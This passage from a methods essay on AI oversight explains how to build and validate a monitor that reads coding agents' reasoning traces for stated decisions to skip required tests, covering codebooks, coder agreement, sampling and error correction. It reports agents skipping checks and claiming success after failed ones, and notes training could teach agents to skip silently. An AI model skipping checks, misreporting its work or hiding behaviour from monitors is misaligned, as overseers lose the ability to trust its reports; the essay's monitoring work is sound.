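But GPT-5 assigned the labels by reading the text, so the text already contained the information the probes needed to find. A classifier that ignores word order is a weak test of how much a reader could learn from the text. A model that represents the meaning of what it writes would pass the probe test even if it reached its answer in a way the text doesn't describe. Jeong and colleagues accept that their labels describe functions expressed in the text rather than hidden mental states, although their conclusion refers to a "faithful" correspondence between text and activity.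 Their results support using the categories to describe a trace, but don't show that the trace describes how the model computed its answer.

### When the monitor is at fault

A monitor can misjudge a trace even when the trace is faithful. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers need to test faithfulness and monitorability separately. They had a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model look for security flaws in code. Probes on the model's internal activity could detect whether its reasoning identified a vulnerability, but classifiers that read only the text did about as well.

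The researchers therefore suppressed the internal signal for identifying a vulnerability. The model's verdict changed on 15 of 59 tasks, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random signals. This is some evidence that the stated step influenced the answer, though with so few tasks the evidence is borderline (p = 0.051).

A jury of three OpenAI models then judged whether each analysis was correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jurors were given the code, the trace, the model's answer and a reference answer. They were right 42% of the time, whereas always answering "correct" would have been right 53% of the time. Two human experts agreed moderately with each other (kappa 0.56), but the jury's kappa with each expert was about 0.15.

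Across three models, the jury recognised only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. This is more worrying than its falling below the baseline of always answering "correct", since that baseline would itself be useless as a monitor. The jury unanimously accepted one claim that hidden null characters, which mark the end of a string, would make a program write past the end of its memory. The flaw did not exist, because the program's functions all stop at the first null character. The jury needed to understand the code to see this, and a more faithful trace would not have helped. The argument therefore holds even though there is only weak evidence that these traces were faithful.

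Li, Ma and colleagues also describe a monitor that succeeded without showing that the traces were faithful. Its task was to identify answers that changed because of a false expert opinion in the prompt, and it got all 22 cases right. But the wrong answers alone were enough to identify those changes, and seven attempts to locate the opinion's influence inside the model failed. The researchers propose that every such study state which property it tested and which links between computation, trace, answer and monitor it only assumed. By that standard, a university could use this monitor to flag similar answers from a tutoring system, but should not show students the traces as an account of how the system reached its answers.

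## Building and testing a scheme for a monitor

Coding agents often skip checks that their instructions require. In *VISTA*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) had 14 agent systems build web and mobile applications from designs and told them to compare each page with its design. The agents skipped this comparison in 73.0% of runs, and in 8.3% they reported success after a failed check. *AgentLens* (2026) lists similar failures in at least 10 of 32 reviews of agents' work, including skipped steps, narrower tests than the user had asked for, and claims that every check had passed when some had failed.

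A developer might therefore want a monitor that flags any segment in which an agent says it will skip a required check. The monitor described below and all its traces and figures are invented.

### The decision and the codebook entry

Suppose a company requires its coding agents to run the full test suite before they hand over a change. When the monitor flags a segment, an engineer takes two minutes to read it and, if the agent has decided to skip the suite, tells the agent to run the tests. A false alarm wastes only two minutes, so the company can accept several for each correct flag.

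Stating the decision first also helps define the label. An agent that says it will run the test suite later doesn't need an engineer yet, so postponing a check should not count as skipping it. The company also keeps the labels out of training, because penalising flagged text could teach agents to skip checks without saying so.

*Attempting rigour and replicability in thematic analysis of qualitative research data* (Roberts, Dowell and Nie, 2019) gives each code a label, a definition, a description, exclusions and examples from the study's interviews. The entry below has similar parts, plus the category coders are most likely to confuse with this one.

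| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Label | Skips a required check |
| Definition | The agent writes that it will not run a check that its instructions require, or will run only part of it |
| What counts | Replacing the check with a narrower one; planning to report the check as done without running it |
| What does not count | Leaving out an optional check; considering a skip without deciding on it; being unable to run the check because a tool is missing; omitting the check without saying so |
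| Nearest category | Postpones a required check: the agent names a later point at which it will run the check |
| Clear example | "The full suite takes 20 minutes, so I'll leave it out." |
| Borderline example | "It's a one-line change, so the unit tests will do." (Counts, because the instructions require the full suite) |

The rule about considering a skip resembles Zhang and colleagues' instruction to their models to label a skill only if a step performs the operation, not if it merely mentions it. The codebook includes a borderline example because checking is a matter of degree. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) scores agents from 0 to 4 on how well they cover the verification a user requires. An agent that tests only the case where everything goes right gets a 2, and one that claims to have verified its work but verified nothing gets a 0. A yes-or-no label has to divide such a scale somewhere,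 and coders will divide it in different places unless the codebook shows them an example close to the line.

### The segment

A segment here is everything the agent writes between two consecutive actions, such as running a command or editing a file. Software can find these boundaries, so coders don't have to agree on them, and researchers can easily match a flag to what the agent did next. Sentences would be too small because an agent could spread a skip over two of them, as in "The suite takes 20 minutes. I'll leave it." A longer segment may also contain plans and calculations, but that doesn't matter when coders only need to decide whether it contains a skip.

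Like the monitor, coders see the agent's instructions and everything it has written so far, but no later text. The tests should also use the same unit as the monitor. *Catching One in Five* (2026) measured an automatic judge's recall per failure pattern but counted its flags per conversation turn, so it acknowledges that its corrected failure rates are only rough illustrations.

### Two coders and a pilot

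A random pilot sample would contain very few skips, so the researchers draw 120 segments mostly from runs whose logs show no full test suite. The segments cover different kinds of task, since a codebook that works for web page tasks may fail for database tasks. Two people then code the segments independently. *Achieving Reliability* recommends sessions of no more than 90 minutes and a coding scheme that fits on one page, or two at most.

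| | Both coders: skip | Only coder A | Only coder B | Neither | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 18 | 12 | 4 | 86 | 0.61 |
| Second round, new segments | 25 | 3 | 2 | 90 | 0.88 |

In nine of coder A's 12 extra segments, the agent had replaced the full suite with a narrower test. The draft codebook does not cover this case, so the researchers add a rule for it. Several other disagreements are about whether the instructions required the check at all. *Achieving Reliability* compares this problem to asking coders whether an animal is a yellow chick or a brown goat, which leaves them unsure what to do with a brown chick. One of its remedies is nested coding. Coders first decide whether a segment concerns a required check. If it does, they then decide whether the agent says it will skip that check.

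In the second round, kappa rises to 0.88. Of the segments that at least one coder marked, both marked 83%, up from 53%. The sample has many skips, and kappa would probably be lower on ordinary traces, where skips are rare.

Coders can also reach agreement for bad reasons when they meet to discuss their labels. In *Navigating Consensus in Team-Based Qualitative Research*, Halpin (2025) recalls one project where coders gave way on one segment to gain support on another, and a second where a medical illustrator often deferred to a more experienced researcher. Halpin recommends comparing labels anonymously before the discussion, having each coder write down their reasoning separately, asking someone to argue against the prevailing view, and recording how the team settled each dispute. The article draws on experience and earlier literature and does not test these remedies, but they take little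 effort. Teams can also let coders change a label only if they can point to a rule in the codebook, adding one if necessary.

Both coders also helped write the rules, and *Inter Coder Agreement in Qualitative Coding* warns that agreement statistics can create an "illusion of rigor" when they come from the team that made the codebook. Two new coders therefore label a final sample, drawn from tasks not used in the earlier rounds.

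### Disagreements worth keeping

Suppose an agent writes, "The automatic tests after handover will catch anything I've missed." One coder thinks the agent has decided to skip the test suite, and the other thinks it is only reassuring itself. The researchers could add a rule that such remarks always count as a decision to skip the tests. Coders would then agree, but the label would hide that the text supports both readings.

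*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three reasons why people's labels differ: they interpret an item differently, they make careless mistakes, or they find two labels reasonable but have to choose one. More careful coding can fix only the mistakes. For the third reason, the paper recommends letting people mark every label they find reasonable, or adding an option such as "maybe".

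In one study's simulations, increasing the number of ratings per item from one to three helped researchers choose a good automatic judge more than any other change they tested. With a "maybe" option, one rating per item did as well as three without it. The evidence from real data is weaker because the case study used existing labels of toxic comments, and the researchers had to assume how people would have answered if they could have chosen more than one label.

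For this monitor, an ambiguous segment should go to an engineer just as a clear skip does, so there is no benefit in making the coders agree on one reading. The researchers can keep "maybe" as a third label and calculate the monitor's recall with and without those segments. They should still correct clear mistakes, and if coders use "maybe" for a large share of the segments they discuss, the codebook probably needs more work.

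### Testing a model coder

The researchers wait until this point to give the codebook to a language model, because earlier they could not have distinguished the model's errors from gaps in the rules.

*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), which studies how models respond when users disagree with them, compares a model coder with two human experts. One expert labelled 320 responses using the same codebook as the model, and a second labelled 100 of them without seeing the other labels. On the hardest question, which had four answers, the model's kappa with the first expert was 0.52 and the experts' kappa with each other was 0.54. The researchers conclude that much of the difficulty lies in the distinction itself. But where the two experts agreed, the model matched them only 44.9% of the time, so it also had difficulties that they did not share. Reducing the four answers to two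 raised this figure to 85.2%. Researchers should therefore report a model's accuracy separately for the segments on which people agreed.

Overall agreement is much less useful when a category is rare. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026), a panel of three models looked for test items where human judges did not support the official answer. The panel classified 95% of the items correctly but found only 11% of the faulty ones. Panels of three people classified 92% correctly but found 46% of the faulty ones.

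### How many segments to label

Suppose 0.5% of all segments contain a skip. A random sample of 200 segments would include one with a skip on average, and 37% of such samples would include none. A model that never flagged anything would label 99.5% of segments correctly.

To measure recall precisely, the researchers need enough real skips. If they have 50 and the model finds 45, recall is 0.90, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.79 to 0.96. If they have only 10 and the model finds 9, recall is still 0.90, but the interval is 0.60 to 0.98. But they would have to sample about 10,000 segments at random to get 50 skips.

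Enriched sampling reduces this work by drawing more heavily from segments that are likely to contain skips. Suppose the company has 100,000 segments, and a search for terms such as "skip" and "leave out" finds 5,000 of them.

| | Segments | Skips among them | Segments labelled | Skips in the sample | Segments that each labelled one represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search matches | 5,000 | 400 | 600 | 48 | 8.3 |
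| All others | 95,000 | 100 | 1,900 | 2 | 50 |

The coders now find 50 skips by labelling 2,500 segments instead of 10,000. Skips make up 2% of this sample, four times the true rate, so the researchers have to weight each skip by the number of segments it represents. This gives 48 × 8.33 + 2 × 50 = 500 skips in 100,000 segments, or 0.5%.

Recall needs the same weighting. Suppose the model finds 45 of the 50 skips. If all 45 are among the 48 that matched the search, its weighted recall is only 375/500 = 0.75. If it finds 43 of those 48 and both of the others, its weighted recall is 0.92. Those two segments account for almost all of the difference. The interval of 0.79 to 0.96 therefore applies only if the 50 skips are a random sample of all skips. An enriched sample needs a wider interval, and the researchers should label more segments from outside the search if they can.

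*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that the image-sharing platform Pinterest has run daily for over a year. The system estimates the share of viewed content that breaks the platform's rules. It uses a risk score to sample suspicious items more often, while giving every item some chance of selection. The final estimate weights items to account for their chances of selection. Across three policy areas, this sampling method multiplied the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11.

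In a simulation with a base rate of 0.5%, Dobi and colleagues found that moderate use of the score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. The most aggressive setting produced an interval 2.9 times as wide as the moderate setting did, because a few items with very large weights dominated the estimate.

### From flags to a corrected rate

Suppose the model's weighted recall is 0.90 and its false-positive rate, the share of segments without a skip that it wrongly flags, is 1%. Of the 500 skips in 100,000 segments, it flags 450. It also flags 995 of the other 99,500 segments, so 31% of its 1,445 flags are correct. An engineer who spends two minutes on each flag would need a little over six minutes on average to find each real skip, and the company can probably spare the time.

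The flags are a poor measure of how often agents say they will skip checks, because the monitor flags 1.4% of segments and the true rate is 0.5%. The flagged rate has two parts:

flagged rate = recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

Solving for prevalence gives the standard correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978:

prevalence = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

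With the unrounded flagged rate of 1.445%, the formula gives (1.445 − 1) / (90 − 1) = 0.005, or 0.5%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula and assumes that the sample used to measure the error rates is independent of the sample whose rate is being corrected.

The accuracy of the corrected figure depends on how well the error rates are estimated. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the flagged rate and the human-labelled sample. Suppose the researchers measured recall on 50 skips and the false-positive rate on 1,000 segments without one. A simple version of the formula gives an interval of 0 to 1.2% for the true prevalence. About 98% of the uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate and almost none from recall. With 10,000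 segments without a skip, the interval narrows to about 0.3–0.7%. Finding more skips would improve the estimate of recall but would hardly narrow the interval, so researchers need to decide whether they mainly want to catch skips or to count them.

The correction matters much less for common categories. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) applied it to a classifier that had found security vulnerabilities in 26.1% of the add-on "skills" people write for AI agents. The classifier's recall was 82.5% and its false-positive rate was 5.8%, yet the corrected figure was 26.5%. For a category as rare as one in a thousand, *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) reports that the corrected count becomes meaningless unless the classifier makes almost no false positives. That study searched police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy and harm to a fetus. It therefore applied the correction only to reports that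 a first search had picked out, 78% of which were real cases.

Segments from the same trace also tend to resemble one another, so 50 skips from five traces are much weaker evidence than 50 skips from 50 traces. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had a similar problem and calculated its intervals by repeatedly resampling whole papers rather than individual comments. The company could resample whole traces in the same way.

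### Comparing flags with actions

So far, all the tests have compared labels with other labels. The company also needs to know whether agents that say they will skip the suite actually do so.

The researchers run the monitor for a trial period in which engineers confirm flags but do not intervene, because intervening would change the outcome. The 100,000 segments come from 2,000 runs, and the engineers confirm at least one flag in 360 of them. Someone who has not seen the flags then checks each run's log.

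| | Agent ran the full suite | Agent did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed flag | 40 | 320 | 360 |
| No confirmed flag | 1,060 | 580 | 1,640 |
| Total | 1,100 | 900 | 2,000 |

The agents skipped the suite in 89% of the runs with a confirmed flag, so the label predicts behaviour well. But these skips account for only 36% of the 900 in total. The researchers read the other 580 traces and found 35 in which the agent said it would skip the suite but the model coder missed the statement. A perfect coder would therefore have caught only 355 of the 900 skips, or 39%. In the remaining 545 runs, the agent never said it would skip the suite, so improving the codebook or the model coder would not catch these skips.

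Reading an agent's log also requires a codebook. *FeatureArc* (2026), a test of coding agents, records the strongest check an agent ran, from relevant tests down to none, and separately records how the last test command ended. One possible result is that the command found no tests to run. Someone who looked only for the command could mistake this for a completed check. *FeatureArc* also records whether there is evidence for an agent's claim that a failure was unrelated to its work.

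The log shows all 900 skipped suites, and the company should use it for checks that leave a clear record. The trace is still useful because a monitor can use it to warn an engineer before the agent hands over its work. It can also help distinguish a deliberate skip from an oversight, and it may be the only evidence for checks that leave no record, such as rereading the instructions.

### When the model or the coder changes

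A new version of the agent may write differently, which can change the monitor's error rates even if the monitor stays the same. Suppose the share of segments in which the agent writes that it will skip a check doubles to 1%, but the wording is vaguer, so recall falls from 0.90 to 0.45. The monitor then flags 1.44% of segments (0.45% correctly and 0.99% falsely), almost the same share as before, so the company sees no change.

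The company could also make the opposite mistake. If the true rate stays at 0.5% but the new version's style raises the false-positive rate from 1% to 2%, the monitor flags 2.44% of segments. Correcting this with the old error rates gives an estimate of 1.6%, so the company would wrongly conclude that stated skips had more than tripled.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how much a judge's error rates can vary with the model being judged. Fiedler had Mistral Large judge two other models' answers to biology questions. The correction for the judge's errors divides by recall minus the false-positive rate, which was 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for the other's. Using one model's error rates to correct both scores made the better model appear worse, with an interval that excluded the true value. Fiedler recommends checking the error rates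 for each model before applying the same rates to several models.

A fall in flags can be as misleading as a rise. *Catching One in Five* examines a judge that found only about a fifth of failures and, on one set of conversations, flagged nothing. It argues that zero flags cannot bound the true failure rate without separate human labels. This is right if the judge's recall on those conversations is unknown, but if recall were known to be 0.2, zero flags in 10,000 segments would mean that the true rate was probably below 0.15%.

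The company should label a new sample whenever the monitored agent changes. When only the model coder or its prompt changes, the company can reuse the old human labels. Dobi and colleagues retest their labelling system at every model update, because recall differed by double digits between the models they tried. They also send a random part of each day's sample to people, and when the measured rate jumps, they relabel the same items before accepting the change as real.

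### What to report

*Achieving Reliability* recommends reporting the size of the sample used to measure agreement and the reason for choosing it. It also advises keeping a separate record of each round, including the version of the coding scheme and every coder's labels. Pinterest stores similar information for each daily run, including the sampling weights and the versions of the policy, prompt and model. For a monitor, a report should include:

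- the decision that the label serves, the full codebook entry and the rule for dividing traces into segments;
- how the researchers chose the segments, with the sampling probabilities and the numbers of segments, traces, tasks and real cases;
- who coded them, what the coders could see, and whether they had helped to write the codebook;
- the full table of the coders' labels before discussion, with a chance-corrected coefficient and their agreement on flagged segments;
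- how the coders settled disagreements, and how many segments they left as "maybe";
- the model coder's version, prompt and context, and its recall, false-positive rate and share of correct flags on fresh traces, each with an interval;
- the flagged rate before and after correction, with an interval for the corrected figure;
- how often the agent's actions matched the flags, and how often the agent did the same thing without saying so; and
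- which version of the agent the tests covered, and the date of the latest test.
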